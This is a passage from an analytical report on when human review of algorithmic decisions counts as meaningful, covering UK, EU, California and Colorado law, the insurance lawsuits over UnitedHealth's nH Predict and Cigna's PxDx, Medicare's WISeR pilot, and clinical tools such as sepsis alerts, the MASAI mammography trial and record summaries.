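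Organisations already seem to differ over what is required. In a draft impact assessment, the ICO (2026) reports evidence that they implement meaningful involvement inconsistently. Consultation on the guidance closed in May 2026. Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* expects a statutory code in 2027, which courts will have to take into account. In November, *AdTech 3.0* (2026), from the ICO's successor, the Information Commission's Office, still described its guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming.

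The same Act has a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions do not count as "entirely automated" if the process includes "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". The claims officer who signs a draft refusal would easily meet this test, because she could reject the draft. The test requires little more than formal authority, while the general rule comes closer to requiring real authority.

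### Material influence and oversight in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act lists purposes for which an AI system is normally high-risk, including evaluating creditworthiness and eligibility for public benefits, and attaches duties to systems built for them. Article 6(3) exempts a listed system if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, for example because it does not materially influence the outcome of decisions.

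As adopted in 2024, the exemption covers systems that perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of completed human work, detect departures from earlier decision patterns without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment, or prepare material for an assessment. A provider that relies on the exemption must document why. But a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, so a lender cannot avoid the duties by having someone carefully review its credit scores.

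Summarizing tools are harder to classify. Software that rates a claimant's health from her medical notes profiles her, but the supplier of a tool that only shortens the notes could call its work preparatory. If the tool leaves out a specialist's letter, that omission may still decide the claim. The supplier classifies the tool by its intended purpose, before any officer has come to rely on its summaries.

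Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. A separate article requires institutions that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

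Meaningful human involvement can take a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR, but a high-risk system stays high-risk under the AI Act however well people oversee it. The trial of physicians trained in AI in Pakistan also suggests that knowing about automation bias doesn't guarantee that people will resist it.

These duties do not apply yet. The omnibus included a separate law on AI, which the EU adopted on 29 June 2026, according to the Society for Computers & Law. The high-risk duties now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026).

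### California and Colorado

California's privacy rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Rijo reports that the duties on automated decisions apply from 1 January 2027. They include giving people notice and, with exceptions, letting them opt out. The rules apply to businesses, so they don't cover a public benefits agency.

A business avoids these duties if a person is sufficiently involved in the decision. The reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, must analyse it with any other information relevant to the decision, and must have authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. The rules set no minimum time per file or minimum override rate.

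Colorado approaches human review differently. In May 2026 the state repealed its 2024 AI act and passed a narrower law, *Senate Bill 26-189* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026). The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company x.AI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

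The law applies when a system's output "materially influences" a consequential decision in fields such as lending, employment or public benefits. The output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking, scoring or recommending. The law firm Ogletree Deakins considers this standard harder to meet than the "substantial factor" standard of the 2024 act. The attorney general must adopt rules on notices and human review by 1 January 2027, and may also add presumptions about what counts as material influence.

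The law firm ZwillGen points out that human review does not automatically exempt a business in Colorado, unlike in California. A business could still argue that a score has no material influence if a person examines every output alongside the inputs and reaches an independent judgment. ZwillGen expects the outcome to depend on how the review works in practice.

The Colorado law provides for meaningful human review mainly as a remedy. Someone who receives an adverse outcome can request it, to the extent that it is commercially reasonable. The reviewer must have training, authority to change the decision, and enough information about how the system produced its output. The reviewer must also consider the available primary evidence and must not "default to the system output". This definition addresses the officer who has stopped reading the notes, but it helps a claimant only if she requests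 a review after a refusal.

The law also excludes tools that people use solely to summarise, draft or route information for human review of administrative processing. A separate exclusion for summaries does not apply if the system also produces a score or other inference that materially influences the outcome. The law may therefore not cover a system that produces a half-page summary with no score, even if the officer reads nothing else. Insurers and health-care providers also have broad exemptions.

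### One workflow under all the tests

A hypothetical lender buys a credit score from an outside agency. All of these laws cover lending, so this one workflow can be tested against each. Software recommends refusing applicants who score below a cut-off and approving those above it. A reviewer gets two minutes per file, or 200 files in a 400-minute day. She has the authority to change any recommendation. She can also open the applicant's bank statements, but rarely has time to. She overrides two recommendations a day, or 1%.

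That 1% is not enough to show how strongly the lender relies on a poor score. Let $o$ be the override rate and $q$ the share of applicants who score below the cut-off. The share of low scorers who end up refused is at least

$$1-\frac{o}{q}$$

If 80 of the 200 applicants score below the cut-off, $q$ is 0.4 and at least 97.5% of those 80 are refused, which fits "almost all cases". If only four score below it, $q$ is 0.02 and as few as 50% of them could be refused. The table assumes that 80 applicants score below the cut-off and that both overrides favour the applicant.

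| Test | Likely answer | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| SCHUFA ruling, applied to the scoring agency | The score is a decision | Refusals among low scorers, and signs that the score caused them |
| Article 22, applied to the lender | Probably an automated decision | What the reviewer reads, and whether she can really change the result |
| UK rules | Probably automated, but lawful with safeguards | A record of her part in each file, her training and the timing |
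| EU AI Act | High-risk, once the duties apply | The system's intended purpose, and whether it profiles people |
| California | Probably covered, because she analyses little besides the score | Her training, authority and analysis of other information |
| Colorado | Probably covered | Whether the score counted for something and changed outcomes |

Suppose the lender then hires more staff and gives each file 20 minutes. Reviewers read the bank statements and write down their own reasons, but they still override only 1% of recommendations. The lender now has a good case under Article 22 and the UK rules that people make its decisions, and it probably falls outside California's rules. Its position under the AI Act hasn't changed, because the system still profiles people.

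The change has a less certain effect on the SCHUFA and Colorado tests. Reviewers still refuse 97.5% of low scorers, and they may be following the score or independently finding the same applicants unsuitable. Records of careful reading cannot fully show which, because a low score may influence how a reviewer who has already seen it reads the statements.

The lender could test this by having reviewers decide 400 applications without seeing the score or the recommendation. Suppose 160 of the applicants score below the cut-off, and reviewers who see the score would refuse about 156 of them. If reviewers also refuse about 156 without seeing it, the lender can argue that the score has little influence. If they refuse only 110, the score accounts for about 46 refusals, whether or not those refusals are correct, and the lender would struggle to argue in Colorado that the score is only advice.

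## Coverage decisions in health insurance

When American health insurers refuse to pay for care, they generally say that a doctor made the decision, even if software handled the case first. Some say so in their coverage documents. Lawsuits against UnitedHealth and Cigna now depend largely on whether a doctor really did decide. In a pilot that began in 2026, Medicare similarly promises that clinicians will make the decision to refuse payment, while it pays technology companies a share of the spending they prevent.

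### The review chain at UnitedHealth

In May 2022 Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle. He had a Medicare Advantage plan, in which a private insurer provides the benefits of Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for older people. The newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered, which is critical of the industry, reports in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* that UnitedHealthcare covered about 19 days of rehabilitation. His family then paid for his care for nearly a year, until he died.

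Lokken's estate is the lead plaintiff in *Lokken v. UnitedHealth*, filed in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used a program called nH Predict in place of physicians to refuse care. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), UnitedHealth Group admits that Lokken's later care was not covered and that it received appeals on his behalf, but denies wrongdoing.

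nH Predict compares a patient with a database of about six million others. Among other things, it estimates how long the patient will stay in a skilled nursing facility, which provides daily nursing or rehabilitation, often after a hospital stay. The tool belongs to naviHealth, which began managing this care for UnitedHealth's plans in July 2019 and became part of the group in May 2020. Two naviHealth managers described its review process in sworn declarations, filed with UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026).

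| Step | Who acts | What they can do | Role of nH Predict, by UnitedHealth's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for admission | About 460 prior-authorization reviewers | Approve, or refer to a physician | Reviewers ran a report when referring a case, until May 2023 |
| Choosing the next review date | About 1,500 care coordinators | Set the date | Helps to set it |
| Review during the stay | The same coordinators | Approve more days, or refer to a physician | None described |
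| Referred case | About 122 physicians, called Medical Directors | Approve or deny | Not used to deny |

The coordinators are nurses and therapists who can approve care but can't deny it. Only a physician who has reviewed the patient's clinical information can deny it. This is a safeguard if the physicians do what the declarations describe. But a patient normally loses coverage only after a coordinator has opened a review and referred the case, and nH Predict helps determine when that review takes place.

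The sworn account is also a little narrower than the argument UnitedHealth's lawyers based on it. They wrote that physicians make adverse decisions "without relying on nH Predict". The declaration they cite says that naviHealth does not use the tool to deny care and that only physicians make those decisions, applying Medicare's criteria. It doesn't say whether physicians see the prediction, but it discloses that for about four years reviewers ran an nH Predict report when they sent an admission request to a physician. This gives the plaintiffs good reason to ask whether physicians read or followed the reports, though it doesn't prove that any did.

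### Why the review date matters

Suppose, for the sake of argument, that no physician ever sees a prediction. A patient needs 30 days of skilled care, and each review carries a small chance $p$ that the coordinator and physician between them wrongly end her coverage. If the reviews are independent, the chance that this happens at least once in $n$ reviews is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If she is reviewed every seven days, she has four reviews in 30 days, on days 7, 14, 21 and 28. If $p$ is 5%, her risk is about 19%. Suppose the software predicts a stay of 16 days, and the coordinator therefore reviews her on days 7, 14 and 16 and every three days after that. She then has seven reviews in the same 30 days, and her risk rises to about 30%. The physicians are as careful as before, and her risk rises only because the prediction led to more reviews.

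These numbers are invented. The declarations say that the coordinator uses clinical judgment and makes the final decision on the schedule, but they do not say that reviews become more frequent around the predicted date. Scheduling reviews by prediction also has sensible uses. Medicare pays for these stays only while the patient needs daily skilled care that she can't practically get elsewhere, and someone who recovers early may be glad to go home. UnitedHealth says that the estimates give coordinators time to arrange home care or order safety equipment before discharge. If a prediction were too long, the plan would pay for days the patient didn't need.

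Researchers could investigate which of these happens by comparing patients in similar condition who received different predictions, perhaps because the model changed between their stays, and checking whether those with shorter predictions were reviewed earlier and lost coverage sooner. Denials that cluster around the predicted date wouldn't answer the question, because the tool may just be good at predicting when people recover.

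HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that internal naviHealth documents set a 2023 goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the projected days, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. This is the strongest evidence against the coordinators' independence. For a single 20-day stay, 1% is less than five hours, so the target presumably applied to an average over many patients. A coordinator with 50 patients and an average prediction of 20 days would have 1,000 predicted days and could exceed them by 10. Two patients who each needed five extra days would use up that margin. She could still approve an extension for a third, but she would miss her target unless another patient left earlier than predicted.

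If that account is right, the prediction worked partly as a budget, and a coordinator would have a reason to refer borderline cases even though she couldn't deny them. UnitedHealth replied that coordinators' performance metrics were irrelevant because they do not deny care. It also offered documents to show that physicians' pay did not depend on how many requests they approved or denied. That is a fair answer about the physicians, but the argument about coordinators assumes that only the final decision affects the outcome.

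### A contract dispute over who decided

In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the Lokken claims because the federal Medicare Act overrides them. The court could not use those claims to decide whether patients deserved more care or whether the clinical judgments were reasonable. Two claims survived, for breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith. UnitedHealth's coverage documents had told members that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make decisions. The court could compare that promise with what the company did. In June 2025 Tunheim refused to reconsider and confirmed that the two surviving claims covered only breaches of those documents.

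The case therefore raises a question close to that of formal and real authority, but as a matter of contract. UnitedHealth has a strong defense if a physician's signature is enough to make the decision hers. But if members were promised that clinicians would control the outcome, the targets, the review dates and the information physicians saw all matter. The wording may help UnitedHealth, since "clinical services staff" could well include the coordinators. No court has yet decided which reading is right.

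UnitedHealth also tried to limit discovery by asking to begin with whether nH Predict had replaced physicians in the named plaintiffs' cases. The court refused in September 2025, partly because splitting discovery would cause delay and duplicate litigation, according to Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*.

In the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (9 March 2026), Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works, what its developers intended it to achieve, and whether they designed it to replace physicians' decisions. The company must also produce records of how it evaluated coordinators and physicians, the savings it expected from buying naviHealth, and its internal AI Review Board's assessment of the tool. Some of this material dates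 back to 2017, so the plaintiffs can compare practice before and after the tool was introduced.

But Elkins let UnitedHealth withhold the tool's data, rules and source code. The plaintiffs can learn what the company wanted from nH Predict and how staff used it, but will find it harder to test whether its predictions were accurate. Elkins also left open whether the tool is used to make coverage decisions, calling that an argument for later in the case.

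The order cites an October 2024 Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The company brought in the contractor and the tool together, so a before-and-after comparison can't separate their effects. The denial rate also appears to cover more than skilled nursing facilities, the only places where UnitedHealth says it uses nH Predict. The increase is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't show what effect the software had.

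The other figure, the "90% error rate" that Mealey's *Magistrate Rules On Discovery Motion In Suit Alleging Insurer Illegally Employs AI* (2026) quotes from the complaint, is the share of appealed denials that were reversed. The complaint also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. If both figures are right, 20 of every 10,000 denied patients would appeal and 18 would win, which reveals very little about the other 9,980. People with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, but people too ill to appeal may also have strong cases. Federal investigators have since found similarly high reversal rates, including 97% for appealed denials of requests that naviHealth processed, but these rates also cover only people who appealed.

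No court has certified *Lokken* as a class action, which would let the named plaintiffs sue for everyone in the same position. In May, *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to move for certification and set December 2027 as the date for trial readiness. On 1 September, *Scheduling Order* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026) gave the plaintiffs until 14 October for their expert evidence and required both sides to propose new dates for the remaining steps, so the certification deadline may have moved.

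How the plaintiffs measure their loss could strongly affect whether the court certifies a class. *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) argues that members overpaid for insurance because they paid for clinician review that nH Predict allegedly replaced. Every member who paid a premium could claim that loss, and the court wouldn't have to decide which members needed a longer stay in a nursing facility. On 1 September the court let UnitedHealth add a defence under the filed-rate doctrine, which can bar damages claims over prices filed with a regulator.

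### Cigna's batch denials

The allegations against Cigna involve much simpler software. Its PxDx process checks whether the procedure on a claim matches a diagnosis for which Cigna will pay, and sends mismatched claims to a company doctor for denial. Drawing on internal documents and interviews with former executives, Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023) reported in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims* that doctors signed these denials without opening patients' files. A former Cigna doctor told them, "We literally click and submit." The plaintiffs' *Third Amended Complaint* (2024) alleges that doctors could deny hundreds or thousands of claims in one batch.

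Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 requests for payment this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to ProPublica's reporting as summarised in InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna says 4th lawsuit still shows no evidence of improper claim denials*. That is about 100 hours in total. One reason to be careful with review time as a measure is that an average doesn't show how long a doctor looked at each claim. A doctor who studied a list of 1,000 claims for 20 minutes and then signed it would produce the same average, though nobody could read 1,000 medical files in that time.

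Cigna has called the ProPublica article "misleading and inflammatory" and says that the lawsuits misunderstand how PxDx works and when the company uses it. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm". It has publicly argued that the process checks billing codes on common, low-cost procedures after treatment, so it doesn't stop anyone from getting care. That is a relevant difference from a coverage decision that ends a nursing stay, although a patient whose claim PxDx denies may still get the bill.

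I think what the doctor adds matters more than whether PxDx counts as an algorithm. If a published policy excludes a test for a given diagnosis and the claim carries the right codes, a doctor who reads the file may have nothing to add, and an insurer could reasonably automate the refusal. The doctor matters when the codes are incomplete or the patient is an exception, and a doctor who signs refusals in batches can't detect those cases. The plaintiffs also say that Cigna promised in its policies that a medical director would decide medical necessity, and that it never presented the process to members as automatic.

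On 31 March 2025 the federal court in California let part of the case go ahead. It dismissed every plaintiff's claim for benefits under ERISA, the federal law on employee benefit plans. By Cigna's account, it also dismissed a separate ERISA claim and a claim under California's unfair competition law for three plaintiffs. The *Joint Scheduling Report* (2025) names six plaintiffs, so those two claims continued for the other three. As in *Lokken*, though by a different legal route, the rest of the case is more about how the insurer reviewed claims than whether it owes a particular payment.

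Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages in the case by August 2026, and its witnesses will give evidence jointly for this case and a similar one in Connecticut (*Joint Stipulation*, 2026). On 30 October, the plaintiffs asked the court to certify a class of 3 million members (Hoff, *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*, 2026). The court's April *Scheduling Order* (2026) set Cigna's reply for 23 December and the plaintiffs' response for 24 February 2027. The plaintiffs filed about two weeks after the deadline in that order, so these dates may have changed too.

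### Medicare's own pilot

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs directly, has required little prior authorization. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports fewer than 400,000 reviews in 2023, compared with nearly 50 million in Medicare Advantage. The Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model expands prior authorization in traditional Medicare. Since January 2026, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, has used private technology companies to review selected services in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The services include skin substitutes, implanted nerve stimulators and some knee surgery.

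A doctor or supplier can request approval in advance or have the claim reviewed before payment. The company uses AI to screen the request against Medicare's coverage rules. Software can help approve a request, but only a licensed clinician can decide that a request fails the rules. As at naviHealth, a person checks the denials, where a mistake can leave a patient without treatment.

The companies earn a share of the spending their reviews prevent. A hypothetical vendor that kept 15% would earn $1,500 for refusing a $10,000 procedure if the refusal stood, and nothing for approving it. CMS also adjusts vendors' pay for quality, but records released in 2026 show that the adjustment is small. If a poor score cut the vendor's pay by 2%, it could make up the loss by preventing about 2% more spending, so the adjustment would do little to discourage it from refusing borderline requests.

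The released records also describe denials and delays, and one vendor that approved every request until its software worked. Patients lost nothing, and approving by default is a humane way to handle a breakdown. But it suggests that the vendor's clinicians weren't screening requests themselves while the software was unavailable. The vendor's review process apparently depended on the software, even though a clinician officially makes each refusal.

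CMS defends WISeR by saying that clinicians, not machines, make the final decision to refuse a request. It says the pilot leaves Medicare's coverage rules unchanged and targets services with a history of waste, fraud or little benefit to patients. Providers can resubmit a refused request as often as they like, and CMS can audit vendors and penalise them for inappropriate denials. These protections are substantial, and a high denial rate could be justified for a service that suppliers have billed abusively. Delays are harder to defend on these grounds, because resubmission takes time even when the request eventually succeeds.

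### What an insurer must do before it denies care

Federal rules allow Medicare Advantage plans to use AI in coverage decisions. A plan must apply traditional Medicare's coverage criteria, and may add its own only where Medicare's are not fully established. It must also consider the individual patient's circumstances. Before the plan issues a denial based on medical necessity, a physician or other appropriate professional with relevant expertise must review it. In guidance to plans in February 2024, CMS gave an example close to the Lokken case. A plan may use software to help predict how long a patient will stay, but it can't end coverage on that prediction alone and must assess the patient's actual condition.

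Several states have gone further for the insurers they regulate.

| Law | Who must decide | Limit on software |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage rules | A physician or other qualified professional reviews medical-necessity denials | Must follow Medicare's criteria and account for the individual patient |
| California, Senate Bill 1120 | A licensed physician or competent health professional | May not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity |
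| Texas, Senate Bill 815 | A human reviewer | May not make an adverse determination, "wholly or partly" |
| Arizona, House Bill 2175 | A medical director, who reviews each medical-necessity denial individually | The director may not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source |

These state laws cover fewer people than they appear to. Federal law displaces most state regulation of Medicare Advantage plans, so California's statute would generally not help a Californian in Lokken's position. Employers that pay their workers' medical claims themselves, instead of buying insurance, are also largely exempt from state insurance rules under ERISA.

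Arizona's requirement, in force since July 2026, is the clearest obstacle to batch denials. If the plaintiffs' description of PxDx is accurate and the denials concern medical necessity, a doctor who signs for 1,000 patients at once does not meet the requirement, because the doctor has not reviewed each case individually. The Texas wording is broad, but an insurer could argue that a program that flags a mismatch for a doctor makes no part of the determination.

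UnitedHealth says under oath that a physician reviews the patient's information before every denial, a process that would on its face satisfy most of these requirements. The CMS guidance prohibits a plan from ending coverage based on a predicted length of stay alone, but it doesn't prohibit the plan from using that prediction to choose when a coordinator next asks whether the patient still needs to stay.

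## Triage, diagnosis and record summaries in clinical care

An insurer can affect a patient's coverage by choosing when to review her stay, even if a doctor makes every decision to deny it. Hospital software can affect care in a similar way before anyone makes a diagnosis. An alert can determine which patient a nurse sees first, and a mark on a scan can draw a radiologist's attention to one spot. A clinician with no time to read a record can rely on a summary instead. The evidence on these uses is very uneven: Swedish researchers tested one way of using AI in mammogram screening on more than 100,000 women, but hardly anyone has measured how summaries affect decisions.

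### Sepsis alerts

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research that links each hour of delay in treatment to a 4% increase in deaths, so hospitals have good reason to want a warning.

In 2018 Epic, an electronic patient records company, released a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. In 2021 researchers outside the company tested the model and found an area under the curve of only 0.63, Sánchez reports. This figure is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so a coin toss would get 0.5. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports results from 0.47 to 0.83 across several validations. One likely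 problem was that the model used antibiotics as a predictor, because a doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which each hospital can adjust using data from its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. The new version's area under the curve was 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original at the same sites. The 2021 result is therefore weak evidence about the current version, but more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original in August 2025.

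### Patients below the threshold

The model produces a new score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, and the hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert. To compare the sites, Wong and colleagues set each site's threshold so that 60% of the patients who developed sepsis crossed it before its onset. The threshold was 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have missed more than 40% of its sepsis patients.

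The published rates imply roughly the following split among Michigan's 32,642 visits.

| | Developed sepsis | Did not | Share with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the threshold | 810 | 5,320 | 13% |
| Below the threshold | 540 | 25,980 | 2% |
| All visits | 1,350 | 31,300 | 4% |

A hospital could truthfully tell its staff that 98% of patients below the threshold don't have sepsis. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because 96% of all patients don't have it.

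Michigan's data cover about 120 days, so the threshold would flag about 51 patients a day. Spending ten minutes on each would take a nurse eight and a half hours. Much of that time might otherwise have gone to patients below the threshold, four or five of whom also develop sepsis each day. Wong and colleagues estimate that staff would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who develops sepsis within the next 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours reduces the number of alerts but doesn't make the remaining ones more accurate.

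Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from the first hour until a blood count is available, and 30% of Michigan's sepsis patients met the criteria in that period, before they had a usable score. The study excluded these patients. If we count them, the alert caught only about 42% of Michigan's sepsis cases in advance. Many of the excluded patients may have been obviously ill when they arrived, in which case an alert would have added little.

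A nurse can examine a patient the software hasn't flagged, but she may treat the absence of an alert as evidence that the patient is well. Wong and colleagues did not measure whether this happens. They counted a patient as having sepsis only if clinicians ordered a culture and gave at least two doses of antibiotics. Clinicians therefore eventually treated all 540 patients below the threshold, which is evidence that staff don't attend only to alerts. But the worst cases, patients whom both the model and the staff missed, would appear in the data as people who never had sepsis.

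For the patients it did catch, the alert typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before a clinician first ordered antibiotics or a relevant test. So it does more than confirm what doctors already suspect, although some may have ordered the tests because of the alert. The study did not measure whether the model reduced deaths. Ideally, Wong and colleagues would have run both versions without showing staff any alerts, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care.

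### The Swedish mammography trial

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram. The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether software could decide which mammograms needed a second reader. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe the procedure in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*.

The software, Transpara 1.7.0, gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of scans at each level. One radiologist read scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. Radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas, but radiologists first read the scan without the marks. They were to recall women in the top 1% of risk for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. For those women, the software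 effectively made recall the default.

The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this procedure or to ordinary double reading. The table combines results from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) and *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and Josefsson, 2026). Its counts of interval cancers come from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

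| | With AI | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

In the trial, radiologists using AI found more cancers with far fewer readings, and their false-positive rate was almost the same as that of radiologists working without it. The trial's main outcome was interval cancers, because these include cancers that the readers missed. Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening.

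The researchers had decided in advance to accept the new procedure if it produced at most 20% more interval cancers. The observed rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The upper end is just within the 20% limit, so the result meets the test, but it doesn't establish that the procedure reduces interval cancers. Lund University's headline, "Fewer missed cancer cases", is accurate as a count but overstates the statistical evidence.

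MASAI is a good example of deliberate delegation. The researchers specified which decision the software would take over, compared the result with existing practice, and planned a safety check after 80,000 women that could have stopped the trial. A radiologist still read every scan, so the software could cancel a second reading but could not clear a woman by itself. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience in breast imaging could read alone. The software failed to analyse 342 scans, which then received ordinary double reading. The safety check was fairly lenient, because it only required readers to find more than 3 cancers per 1,000 women, when double reading found about 5.

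The trial also tested how radiologists reacted to the scores and marks, so its results already include any automation bias. It can't separate the effect of the marks from that of the scores. Marks can mislead. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* reviewed 46 interval cancers in women screened with three-dimensional mammograms. The software had marked the right place in 16 and the wrong place in 11. Screening had not caught any of these cancers, so the figures don't show how often marks are wrong in general.

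It is less clear whether the additional diagnoses helped the women who received them. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other 65 may be cancers that the next screening round would have found, and some may be due to chance. Others may be cases of overdiagnosis, in which doctors find and treat a cancer that would never have caused harm. Somewhat reassuringly, most of the additional invasive cancers were small and had not spread to the lymph nodes, and there was no increase in the lowest grade of non-invasive cancer. But, as Sánchez points out, MASAI did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

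The MASAI trial used one reading centre, one manufacturer's mammography machines and one version of the software. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* found that version 2.1 gave the top score to 93.5% of cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for version 1.7. This is probably an improvement, but it changes who gets a second reader. Many Swedish regions have already started to use AI in screening. MASAI's results support this as long as the regions keep close to the procedure it tested, but they can't show whether radiologists will keep their skills after years of reading far fewer scans.

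### What summaries leave out

A clinician who reads a summary of a patient's record may never open the full record, whereas a radiologist with a marked scan still has the whole image in front of her.

*Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025), a London School of Economics study, tested four language models' summaries of social workers' notes on 617 older people in London. Rickman made a second version of each note, changing only the person's gender, and had the models summarise both versions. Any consistent difference between the summaries would come from the model, not the person's needs.

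Meta's Llama 3 showed no significant differences by gender. For men, Google's Gemma used about 5% more words on physical health and 8% more on mental health. It also described men's needs more directly. In one pair of summaries, it described the man as having "a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility" and the woman as "independent and able to maintain her personal care". The models rarely invented diagnoses. Rickman searched all the summaries for 54 medical terms and found 18 cases in about 1.6 million checks, so he attributes the differences mainly to omission.

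The study used small models from 2024 and notes of at most 500 words, so it is poor evidence of how a current product would perform. It also did not measure care decisions. Its most useful finding for a hospital or council is that two models of similar size and age can differ this much, so the buyer has to test the one it plans to use.

Omissions also occur in notes by AI scribes, which listen to an appointment and draft the clinical note. All six products tested in *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* left something out at least once. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* describes omissions as the most common error in such notes. *For the record*, a 2026 review, warns that they can be serious enough to change a patient's treatment.

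But clinicians leave things out too. *Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds* reports that omissions are common in existing intensive-care documentation. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, assessors compared 18 pairs of notes on the same appointments. They scored the AI notes higher for thoroughness (4.56 out of 5 against 3.94) and slightly lower for accuracy (4.67 against 4.83). Eighteen pairs is weak evidence, but it is a reason not to assume that a handwritten or typed note is complete.

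Whether anyone notices an omission depends on who reads the note. The doctor who saw the patient may remember a missing symptom when she signs, but the next doctor can't. Out-of-place advice is easier to spot. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes a heart clinic draft that included the line "Advice: continue chemotherapy" after a patient had talked about past cancer treatment. Formal checks cover few notes. In the pilot behind *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians formally assessed 356 of 7,545 notes for errors, apart from whatever reading they gave each note before signing it.

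### A true summary that delays a visit

Suppose a council has more requests for home care than it can assess at once. It gives each person 1 point for living alone, 2 for having no carer, 2 for poor mobility and 3 for a recent fall. Anyone with 5 points or more gets a visit within two days, and everyone else waits up to four weeks.

Mrs Smith is 84 and lives alone without a carer. She walks with difficulty and fell last month, but she can wash and dress herself. She scores 8 points based on her record. The care manager has 60 requests to sort that morning and reads only the summary: "Mrs Smith is 84 and lives alone. Despite some limitations, she washes and dresses herself." With only this information, the manager scores her at 1 point and books a visit in four weeks.

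Both sentences are true, so a reviewer who checked them against the record would find no error, and the council could report that the summary was 100% accurate. To catch the problem, the reviewer would have to start with the record and check whether each fact that affects the points appears in the summary. Rickman expects that an in-person assessment would correct some misleading impressions. But here the summary determines when that assessment happens, and Mrs Smith could fall again before then.

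### Independent review under the FDA guidance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. A 2016 law exempts decision support for health professionals if it meets four conditions, which the agency interprets in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The guidance is final but not legally binding. To qualify for the exemption, the software must:

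1. not analyse medical images or signals such as a heart trace;
2. work with medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines;
3. support a professional's decision or give her recommendations, without replacing her judgment;
4. aim to let her independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she doesn't rely primarily on it.

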